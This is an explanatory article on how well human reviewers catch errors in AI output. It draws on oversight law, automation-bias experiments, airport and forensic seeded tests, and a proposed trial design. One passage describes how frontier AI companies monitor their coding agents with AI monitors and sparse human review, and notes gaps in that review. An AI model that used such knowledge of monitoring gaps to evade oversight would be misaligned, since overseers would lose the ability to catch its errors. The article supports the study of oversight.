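# Do human reviewers catch AI errors at work? Evidence from field trials and seeded errors

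## What catching an AI error means

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks what an AI system produces and can correct it or stop it. For example, a radiologist confirms or rejects the regions that software has marked on a head scan, or a senior engineer reads a change that a coding model wrote and decides whether it goes live. Oversight works only if the person notices when the output is wrong, so the practical question is how many errors get through when somebody signs off on AI output.

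In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when needed, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The forms of oversight they describe range from taking over when the system fails to the most demanding, in which person and system together outperform either alone. Error detection falls between these two. Most sign-off rules require it, which means that a person looks at an output, decides whether it is wrong, and overrides it if it is.

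### Who relies on the answer

The EU's AI Act makes such checking a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

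None of this is binding yet. The original date for most high-risk uses was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists these as employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. For AI in products already covered by EU product law, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

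Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, reads "effective" as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which suggests measurement but sets no threshold. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways an auditor might check compliance. The first is a checklist of items such as whether there is a stop button, whether the overseer has been trained and whether anyone has told the overseer about over-reliance. The second is to have overseers monitor a system for a set time and record whether they detect the wrong outputs. A checklist is cheap but may certify oversight that does not work. Testing needs expertise and money, and probably has to be repeated whenever the system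 or the staff change. They warn that without concrete standards virtually any set-up could pass as compliant. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of over-reliance, and so does not adequately address the design and working context that cause it.

Employers also write sign-off rules, which establish who must review AI output but not how many errors the reviewer will catch. Naito (2026) observes in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on review capacity, that deployment guidelines commonly require a qualified person to check an output before it takes effect. Citing the Financial Times, The Decoder reported in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* that after a run of outages, Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted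 changes. But Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement, that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

AI developers also rely on human checking earlier, when they train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they rated well. If a rater misses an error, training can reinforce it. This risk is one motive for research on scalable oversight, which develops methods to help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided.

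### Counting catches and escapes

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, corrects or refuses to follow. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags or changes. An *escape* is a wrong output that passes review and takes effect. *Error prevalence* is the share of all reviewed outputs that are wrong. When errors are rare, correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones, so a reviewer with a low false alarm rate can still make more mistakes than they prevent.

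Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong (a prevalence of 2%). The reviewer catches 80% of the wrong outputs and mistakenly flags 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer therefore catches 16 errors, misses 4, and flags 49 of the 980 correct outputs. Suppose also that every flag changes the output, so that caught errors are corrected and mistakenly flagged outputs become wrong. The table compares this reviewer with one who approves everything and one who barely looks, catches 10% of errors and raises no false alarms.

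| Reviewer | Errors caught | Escapes | Good outputs flagged | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 16 | 4 | 49 | 94.7% |
| Catches 10%, wrongly flags none | 2 | 18 | 0 | 98.2% |

The reviewer who barely looks has the highest accuracy, and the one who removes four fifths of the errors has the lowest. Review changes accuracy by *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the prevalence of errors, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. For the reviewer who removes four fifths of the errors, this is a gain of 1.6 percentage points and a loss of 4.9. Accuracy rises only when prevalence exceeds *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 5.9% for this reviewer. If the same person, with the same catch and false alarm rates, reviewed a system that is wrong 10% of the time, accuracy would rise from 90% to 93.5%.

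Whether the careful reviewer is worth having depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, 16 prevented escapes outweigh 49 false alarms if an escape does more than about three times the damage of a false alarm. A missed brain haemorrhage easily meets that threshold when a false alarm means a second look at a healthy scan, but a missed clumsy sentence in an internal memo may not. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so it cannot measure oversight by itself. A usable measurement includes separate catch and false alarm rates, along with the prevalence of errors in the reviewed material.

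The catch rate alone can also mislead. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity, or how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, or how readily the reviewer reports an error on given evidence. In the textbook version of the theory, where the evidence for right and wrong outputs has the same bell-shaped spread, the reviewer in the example could raise the catch rate from 80% to 95% without any gain in sensitivity, by flagging on weaker suspicion. The false alarm rate would then rise from 5% to 20%. Escapes would drop to 1, but the number of good outputs flagged would rise from 49 to 196.

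These numbers are also hard to obtain in a real workplace because, as Naito points out, institutions observe only the errors that reviewers detect. The employer in the example sees 65 flags, 16 of them justified, but cannot tell from that record whether 4 errors escaped or 40. Naito calculates the number of escapes as volume times error probability times one minus the detection rate. A better model lowers the error probability but need not reduce escapes, because volume may grow and the catch rate may fall, since people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). If prevalence in the example fell from 2% to 1% and the catch rate from 80% to 60%, 4 errors would still escape. These figures are illustrative, and how far catch rates actually fall has to be measured.

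### How a reviewer misses an error

A reviewer can fail to check the evidence, check it but not notice the error, or notice the error but not act on it. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) report a Berlin experiment that distinguished these failures. They trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the student could check against tank levels, flow rates and history graphs before confirming it. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the computer could record which readings each student viewed. The experimenters warned the students that the aid was imperfect and told them always to cross-check. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. As soon as the student accepted or rejected it, the experimenters stopped the program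 and asked what the readings had been.

Eleven of the 88 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they had seen; three of these reported a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. One knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could give no clear reason. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar gaps in recall, which suggests that the gaps were linked to accepting the wrong diagnosis and were more than ordinary forgetting. Eleven people are too few to estimate how common each failure is, but their cases show that a log of what a reviewer opened is not proof that the reviewer checked it.

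The usual name for the broader problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it warrants. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) traces the term to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka in 1996, and reports that in earlier experiments with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) stresses that the tendency can persist even when people have contradictory information. Complacency is the closely related habit of not monitoring a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments, found it in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not cure it.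 Seeing the aid fail did seem to help the Berlin students. Of those who had already seen it fail once, 4.5% accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of those who had not.

Automation bias is only one possible explanation for a low catch rate, since reviewers may simply lack the time or information to find errors. In workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran with psychologists and computer scientists for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. Software developers deal with similar time pressure by relying on tests instead of checking the code themselves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17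 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, who use AI agents to write code, and found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Relying on tests is often sensible, but errors that the tests do not cover will go unnoticed.

In the Berlin study, the least common failure was noticing an error but not acting on it, and students there had nothing to lose by rejecting the aid. At work, rejecting an output can have consequences. An engineer who suspects a fault an hour before a release has to weigh a delay against the chance that the fault is real. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful intervention depends on whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and on whether intervening is feasible given the effort, cost and time available. Failures to act need different remedies from failures to notice, because more checking time doesn't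 help a reviewer who already knows the output is wrong but has no power to stop it.

### Kinds of evidence

Much of the research on oversight does not observe people at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the field as largely conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The evidence falls into five kinds, listed here roughly from most to least realistic. In the more artificial studies, researchers can control which outputs are wrong, but the deadlines, boredom and consequences of the job are missing.

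A covert test inserts a realistic case with a known error into live work without the reviewer's knowledge. It can show how often people catch that error on an ordinary day.

A randomized trial in a working service randomly assigns real cases or staff to different arrangements, such as working with or without AI advice. It can show whether the arrangement changes outcomes, but often not which errors the reviewers missed.

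Accidental failures happen in real work, but they are documented only in records that people made for other purposes. Researchers can learn from these records that an error escaped and who handled it, but not how many similar errors people caught.

In a staged work experiment, professionals do a version of their job for a study, with no real consequences for third parties. The experiment can measure both their catch rate and their false alarm rate on material with known right answers.

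A laboratory task, such as the Berlin simulation, can isolate the effect of one factor, for example having seen the aid fail before, but its participants have little at stake in the answer.

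## Seeded errors in live work

An employer can measure how many errors reviewers catch and miss by planting known errors, called *seeded errors*, in the work they check. Airports have used this method for many years. No published trial is known to have planted errors in a generative AI system's output during live work and reported how many the human reviewers caught.

The gap extends to the companies that build the most capable models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how these companies check their own AI agents, which write most of their research code. Other AI models monitor the agents and flag anything that looks harmful, and people review a small selection of the flags. Apollo Research, the testing organisation that published the report, has planted failures of varying severity in real records of agent activity to see what the automated monitors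 at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the flags. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Such a test would have to measure the share of flaws caught by the whole review process, as well as the reviewers' own catch rate. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. AI systems filter and summarize the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts, or 1 in 2,000. If a tester planted 200 flaws and 20 reached a person, who caught 16, the human catch rate would be 80%, but the company would have caught only 8% of the flaws. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies report the share of seeded flaws that get past the monitors and the people together. For decisions that a company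 reserves for humans, such as whether to deploy a model, they suggest planting flawed AI proposals and counting how many the decision-makers override.

### Planted errors in police reports

One commercial product plants errors in AI-written text that people check as part of their job. Draft One, made by the police technology company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and submits. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a police department can switch on a setting that inserts obviously false sentences into the drafts. One of the guide's examples describes an international spy network made up of highly trained squirrels. The sentences don't appear in the preview, only once the officer inserts the draft into the report. The officer cannot copy or submit the text until they have removed all of them. The officer must also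 type their name under a statement, which by default says that they have reviewed the report in detail.

This setting is a safeguard and cannot produce a catch rate, because officers end up removing every planted sentence, whether they spotted it on a first reading or only after the software rejected the report. The guide's list of audit events includes draft requests and the officer's signature, but not failed attempts to submit. If the software recorded how many planted sentences remained at the first attempt, a department could estimate how many of its officers skim, but it would still learn little about how well they catch realistic errors. Anyone who reads the sentence about squirrels knows it is false, whereas a threat attributed to the wrong speaker looks fine until the officer compares it with the recording or their own memory.

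Few police departments seem to have wanted even this much. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), an American Civil Liberties Union paper, quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it." EFF, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that on at least three occasions a software bug had let officers bypass the safeguards meant to make them read the drafts.

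Natural errors in these reports are also hard to count. An Axon executive told prosecutors that the company deliberately did not store the original draft because doing so would create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Without the draft, nobody can tell which sentences the officer changed. New legislation has since prompted Axon to develop an option to keep the draft, but the option is off by default and the stored version leaves out any planted errors. A department that turns it on can compare the draft with the final report and count the changes. But an unchanged sentence may be correct or may contain an error the officer missed, so somebody would still have to check a sample of reports against the footage.

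### Rearranged fingerprint matches

The closest thing to a seeded-error trial of machine output in live work comes from fingerprint examination and predates generative AI. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an automated fingerprint identification system compares it with a database and returns a list of similar prints, with the most probable match first. An examiner then compares the candidates with the crime-scene print and decides whether to identify one as the source, exclude it, or call the comparison inconclusive.

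In a 2012 study, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 such lists as part of their normal casework, an average of 160 each. The lists required 55,200 comparisons, or 15 per list. The researchers placed the true match at or near the top of some lists, placed it at or near the bottom of others, and left it out of the rest. When the true match was low on the list or missing, the print at the top was a wrong suggestion that looked like the machine's best match.

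The true match's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or wrongly called it inconclusive. Examiners spent more time on whichever print came first, and their false identifications clustered near the top of the list. Some examiners identified the wrong person from the top of a list even though the right one was further down. Such a false identification is an escape that can connect an innocent person to a crime. The match scores displayed next to the prints did not affect the examiners' decisions.

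The study shows that the order of a machine's output can change what experts conclude from the same evidence, even during their ordinary work. It is less clear why. The examiners may have trusted the ranking, which would be automation bias, or they may have looked harder at whatever came first, as people often do with long lists. The finding about scores fits the second explanation slightly better, because examiners who deferred to the machine's ranking might be expected to defer to its scores too. Giving examiners a list they knew was in random order would help separate the two explanations.

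The error rates also don't transfer directly to ordinary work. Most true matches come first on a real list, so concentrating on the top candidates is usually a good use of an examiner's time. The researchers moved matches down the list, so this habit led to errors more often than it normally does. The same problem arises with any ranked AI output, such as a list of job applicants or a queue of suspicious payments. Concentrating on the top is efficient as long as the ranking is good, but it keeps reviewers from noticing when the ranking is bad.

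### Threat image projection at airports

The largest seeding programmes involve no AI output. American regulators require seeded tests of airport screeners and clinical laboratories. The laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. Airport data, and the forensic and journal data described below, measure how well people check things in general. Their catch rates can't be used as estimates for AI output, because the reviewer of a bag or a manuscript usually has no machine recommendation to rely on. The data can still show how seeded scores relate to performance on real cases and how much a catch rate depends on the kind of error.

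At airports the method is called threat image projection. A screener checks X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually for about 20 minutes before rotating to another position. In typically 1% to 4% of cases, the system projects a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item onto the image of a real bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. If the item was projected, the machine immediately indicates this and removes it, and the screener examines the bag again. Otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. If the screener lets a projected item through, the system records a miss.

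Airports also use the projections to counter the prevalence effect, since real bombs are very rare. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize staff based on their results.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether these scores reflect the ability to find real items. They analysed cabin baggage screening at a European airport from July 2015 to June 2019, covering 728 screeners and 1,199,838 seeded images. The airport seeded 2.9% of bags, which implies that the screeners checked around 40 million bags. The screeners knew that the system was monitoring them.

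For comparison, the airport ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their hand luggage. The analysis covered nearly 1,200 of these tests on about 470 screeners (the paper gives slightly different totals in different places). The screeners found the item 79% of the time. With this many tests, chance alone would move that rate by only two or three percentage points.

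Seeded hit rates were higher than those in the covert tests. They averaged below 90% for the first two and a half years and rose over the period as a whole. Taken at face value, a 90% score would mean that 10 of every 100 real items escape, while the covert tests suggest about 21. Buser and colleagues warn against taking the scores at face value because real items are harder to detect on average than projected ones. They cite Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), who found that screeners at an international airport judged about a third of projected images to contain artifacts and look unrealistic. A screener who notices an artifact, such as an odd edge around a projected gun, can tell that something is there without being able to recognize guns.

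The rise over time is also ambiguous. Screeners may have improved through experience, training and selection. They may also have come to recognize the images, since each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 of them and the airport had to replace only a tenth each year. The data could not separate these explanations. An employer who reuses a small stock of planted AI errors would have the same trouble telling whether reviewers were getting better at finding errors or remembering ones they had already seen.

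The seeded scores overstated performance but helped to rank screeners. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's seeded hit rate, the odds of finding the item in a covert test were nearly 1.5 times as high (1.481 in the paper's text, 1.463 in its results table). Given the overall average of 79%, a screener one standard deviation above the mean would find about 85% of covert test items, and a screener one standard deviation below would find about 72%. That difference is useful, but the better screeners would still miss about one item in seven. Earlier evidence was mixed. Mitroff and colleagues (2017) found a correlation of 0.31 between seeded and covert results in one data set and none in another.

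The catch rate in the covert tests also depended heavily on what the tester planted. The airport's quality control team rated the difficulty of each test. Compared with the easiest category, the odds of detection were about a third as high in the middle category and about an eighth as high in the hardest. The team reviewed these ratings after each test, so knowing the outcome may have influenced the ratings and exaggerated the differences between categories. The odds of finding a knife were also about half those of finding a gun. The 79% therefore applies to a particular mix of hidden items, and the same screeners would have scored lower if the airport had chosen harder ones.

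The system could not provide a false alarm rate, because its counts of rejected bags included many that broke other rules, such as those on liquids. A high hit rate on seeded items may therefore partly reflect screeners' readiness to flag bags. Some airports use complete stored images of bags, including harmless ones, so they can measure false alarms. A seeded test of AI review would likewise need to include outputs that the tester knows to be correct.

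#### How many seeds a fair score takes

A screener who happens to receive easy images will look better than one who receives hard ones. The more images each screener sees, the more this luck evens out. Psychologists describe the result as *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have reliability

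*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

a relation known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Buser and colleagues checked it by splitting each screener's seeded images into two halves and correlating the scores, and it predicted the observed reliabilities well. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for comparing groups. By the formula, reaching 0.9 takes about 3.9 times as many, and the paper's own estimate is 357. Textbooks recommend reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual.

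As scores rose, it took more images to measure each screener reliably, because nearly all screeners found nearly everything and few misses remained to distinguish them. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images per screener, more than any screener saw.

Reviewers of AI output would struggle to reach these numbers. At the airport's seeding rate of 2.9%, a reviewer would have to check about 3,400 outputs to see 100 planted errors. Airport screeners saw an average of 345 seeded images every six months, so they reached 100 within two months. A lawyer who checks 20 AI-drafted documents a day would need about 170 working days. Pooling a whole team's results is more practical, but the pooled catch rate is weak evidence of whether a particular reviewer is fit to sign off.

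Covert tests are even rarer. The analysis had an average of 2.5 covert tests per screener, compared with more than 1,000 seeded images, so the covert tests could establish the airport's overall catch rate but not grade individuals. Seeded images, which are plentiful but somewhat too easy, complement covert tests, which are realistic but expensive.

### Blind cases in a forensic laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas has extended covert testing to expert judgement. Its quality staff invent cases with known answers and submit them as ordinary police evidence, alongside real cases. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers 376 fingerprints submitted in 144 such cases over about two and a half years.

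The examiners made no false identifications, although they made other kinds of error. This is encouraging, but even if each of the 376 prints had offered an independent chance of a false identification, a true rate of up to about 0.8% would be compatible with seeing none. The result therefore doesn't contradict the false identifications in the study by Dror and colleagues, which covered far more comparisons and used deliberately arranged lists.

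Houston's examiners also used an automated database search. When the database contained the person who had left the print, only 41.7% of searches returned a list that included that person. An examiner who correctly rejects every candidate on a list without the right person avoids a false identification but still doesn't know whose print it is. Omissions like this are hard to catch in any AI output. A reviewer can check what a summary includes against the source, but has to read through the source to notice what the summary leaves out.

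The laboratory's firearms results raise the separate question of how to count a reviewer who declines to decide. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 invented cases in which examiners had to judge whether the same gun had fired particular bullets or cartridge cases. None of their conclusions was plainly wrong, but they called 40.3% of the comparisons inconclusive where the true answer was a definite yes or no. The examiners were right 100% of the time if these answers are left out, and about 60% of the time if they are counted as failures.

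Neither number suits every purpose. Some of the bullets were in poor condition, so an inconclusive answer could be the proper response to weak evidence, but it could also be a way for an examiner to avoid being wrong. The equivalent in AI review is marking an output as doubtful and passing it to a colleague. If this stops a wrong output from taking effect, it should count towards the catch rate. But a reviewer who does the same with 40% of correct outputs has a false alarm rate of 40% and leaves most of the work to the colleague. A seeded trial that records only "accepted" and "rejected" would not show how often reviewers pass outputs on.

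Covert tests work only if reviewers don't recognize them. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2020) report that a forensic laboratory completed 901 blind samples between 2015 and 2018, in departments including toxicology and drug analysis. Analysts identified 51 of the samples as tests, or nearly 6%. The true share may be higher, since an analyst can suspect a test without reporting it. Still, the figure suggests that a laboratory can hide most test cases from analysts for years if it carefully imitates the paperwork and packaging of real ones. Imitation may be easier with AI output, because planting an error in a document requires no physical evidence.

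### Flawed manuscripts sent to journal reviewers

Checking a scientific manuscript for mistakes resembles reviewing AI-written text more closely than screening bags does. The reviewer has a long, fluent document, limited time and no list of possible errors. The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, has twice tested its reviewers with planted errors.

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses in design, analysis or interpretation to a paper already accepted for publication. They sent the altered paper to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports. On average, the reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference to the number they found. Nearly half of the reviewers did not return a report,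 and the trial can't show whether they would have found more or fewer weaknesses.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a larger trial with 607 reviewers. The researchers sent each reviewer three papers, each containing nine major and five minor planted errors, and randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. On the second and third papers they found 2.71 and 3.0. Training had only a small effect, which is discouraging for policies that rely on a short course to make human oversight effective.

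The journal percentages measure something different from the airport's 79%. Each airport test contains one item, which the screener either finds or misses. The journal figures give the share of individual errors that a reviewer mentioned, and a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the others. If reviewers caught each of nine major errors independently with a probability of 29%, about 95% of reviewers would notice at least one. The true share would be lower, because a careless reader tends to miss several errors at once. Reviewers who recommended rejection found more of the errors. Over 60% of them noticed that the randomization was biased, a basic fault in a clinical trial, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers.

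Which count matters depends on what the reviewer does after finding an error. An editor who rejects a manuscript for one serious flaw also keeps the other eight from being published. A police officer or lawyer who finds one error in an AI draft will more often correct it and approve the rest, so every error the reviewer missed goes out under a human signature.

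## Designing a seeded-error trial of AI review

Suppose reviewers at an accounting firm each approve 20 AI-drafted client reports a day, and about 2% of the drafts contain an error. The firm wants to know whether reviewers would catch more errors if they had to open the source document behind every figure. It can plant known errors in some drafts, apply the rule to part of the work and compare catch rates. There is no published trial to follow, so a designer has to draw on work from airports, forensic laboratories, software review and experiments in which people search images for rare targets.

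### Choosing what to randomize

The firm can apply the rule to randomly chosen drafts, reviewers or teams. Randomizing drafts needs the fewest seeds, because every reviewer works both with and without the rule and differences in skill cancel out. But a reviewer who has to open the sources for half the drafts may start doing so for the rest, which would hide part of the rule's effect. Randomizing reviewers avoids this, although colleagues may still copy each other. Randomizing teams limits that copying but needs many more seeds. Randomizing reviewers is a reasonable compromise for a rule meant to change habits, while randomizing drafts suits questions such as which kinds of error people miss.

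In every case a computer should choose which drafts receive which seeds, so that nobody can steer the hard ones towards one group.

### Planting errors and scoring the reviews

Each seeded error needs a known right answer. Two specialists can check a draft against its sources before someone changes one fact in it. Another specialist then confirms that the new version is wrong and that the reviewer's documents are enough to show it. Without this check, good reviewers can get poor scores. At the Houston forensic laboratory, which mixes invented cases with real ones, Hundl and colleagues traced the unexpected results to the preparation of the samples. One analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to be cocaine, because the quality staff had contaminated it.

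In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) planted errors in short financial briefs. A program could check every figure against company filings. The errors were plausible slips: a figure from an earlier period, a year-to-date total in place of a quarterly one, another company's figure, transposed digits, or a profit margin calculated from the wrong number. The reviewers were AI models, and they caught 89% of the figures taken from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

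Because seeded errors vary this much in difficulty, the firm should grade them before the trial and give each group the same mix of easy and hard ones. It can have employees from another office review the seeded drafts in a pilot, then grade each error by the share of them who catch it.

A seeded error counts as caught only if the reviewer flags or corrects the passage that contains it. A reviewer who returns the draft because of a clumsy sentence elsewhere has stopped the error from getting through only by luck.

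Specialists count false alarms by checking a random sample of the flags on unseeded drafts, without knowing which group each reviewer belongs to. They need to separate mistaken corrections from style changes and from natural errors that the reviewer caught.

The usual measure of sensitivity, *d′*, should not change when a rule merely makes people more suspicious. It equals *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *c* is the catch rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. But Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that *d′* fell when they told 31 airport screeners to flag bags more readily, as if the screeners had become less able. One possible reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to recognize than others, which is also true of AI errors.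 They recommend also reporting a corrected measure,

*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*c*) − *s* × *z*(*f*)],

with *s* set at 0.5.

In the earlier example, flagging on weaker suspicion raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% and the catch rate from 80% to 95%. With *s* at 0.5, the same shift would raise the catch rate to only 89%. *d′* would drop from 2.5 to 2.1 even though the reviewer's ability had not changed, while *d*ₐ would stay at 2.1.

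### Withdrawing the seeds that reviewers miss

A seeded error that a reviewer approves could mislead a client, so the firm needs to hold approved reports in a release queue. When a reviewer approves a seeded draft, software restores the original wording of the seeded passage and keeps the reviewer's other edits. Someone outside the review team confirms the restoration before the report goes out. The software should also restore the original wording when the reviewer catches the error, in case the reviewer's correction is wrong. If the software fails, no reports should leave the queue.

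A queue cannot stop a reviewer from quoting a seeded figure to a client by phone, so the firm should exclude urgent drafts and any whose contents reviewers tend to pass on before approval. The Houston laboratory also keeps searches for its fake cases within a local database. It registers staff fingerprints there under false names and presents the cases as burglaries or car thefts, because its procedures limit searches for such crimes to that database.

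### How many seeds the trial needs

Suppose that reviewers now catch 80% of seeded errors and the firm wants to be able to detect a rise to 90%. By convention it accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If every seed gave independent information, the number needed in each group would be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1] / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196.

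The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the chosen significance and power.

Results for seeds that go to the same reviewer are not independent, because a careful reviewer tends to catch more of them. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how similar results are within a reviewer, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *m* seeds per reviewer, the required number of seeds is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.1 and each reviewer sees 20 seeds, the factor is 2.9 and each group needs about 570 seeds, or 28,500 reviewed drafts at a seeding rate of 2%. The table shows how the total changes with the number of seeds per reviewer.

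| Seeds per reviewer | Seeds per group | Reviewers per group | Drafts per group | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 275 | 55 | 13,750 | 13 |
| 10 | 375 | 38 | 18,750 | 25 |
| 20 | 570 | 29 | 28,500 | 50 |
| 50 | 1,160 | 24 | 58,000 | 125 |

Adding reviewers is more efficient than testing the same ones for longer. With a correlation of 0.1, fewer than 20 reviewers could not reach the target, however many seeded errors each saw.

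The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. At the European airport described earlier, 93 seeded images gave a reliability of 0.7, which implies a correlation of only about 0.02 between single images. With that correlation and 20 seeds per reviewer, the trial would need about 290 seeds per group. Reviewers of AI drafts may differ from one another more than screeners, who all do the same tightly regulated task, so the firm should estimate the correlation in a pilot.

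Randomizing drafts instead would take about 180 seeds per group if the rule helped all reviewers about equally. Randomizing teams would take about 1,270 seeds per group, or seven teams, if each team has ten members who see 20 seeds each and the correlation between teammates is 0.02 on top of the assumptions in the table.

The analysis also has to allow for clustering. In a simulation with 16 workers, Lijo found that 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time when the method treated tasks as independent.

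The firm should also record reviewing time, since a higher catch rate may not justify the extra time. If 2% of drafts are wrong, raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% prevents two escapes per 1,000 drafts. If opening the sources adds three minutes per draft, preventing each escape takes 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours. Lijo calls this figure the *break-even defect cost*. The rule is worthwhile only if an escape costs the firm more than 25 hours of reviewing does.

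### Seeds that are easier than natural errors

Airport screeners scored better on projected items than on real ones in covert tests, and planted AI errors could likewise make reviewers seem better than they are. Lijo warns that seeded defects can overstate detection, but could not check for this because the AI system that wrote the briefs made no natural errors in 140 of them. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), which Lijo cites, tested five language models as code reviewers on 100 code changes with planted bugs and 50 changes from real projects. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the changes with planted bugs and 0.066 on those from real projects. F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are justified, and runs from 0 to 1.

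That gap is probably too large for seeding alone to explain. The changes with planted bugs had a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 for the real changes, so the models had much more to search through in the real ones. The scoring also differed. For the real changes, a program assumed that a bug was located in the lines programmers had altered to fix it, although some of those alterations may have been just tidying. On a separate set of 50 real changes, for which people had written down the problems to find, the same model scored 0.364. The study therefore supports the warning, but it cannot show how much a seeded trial would overstate human catch rates.

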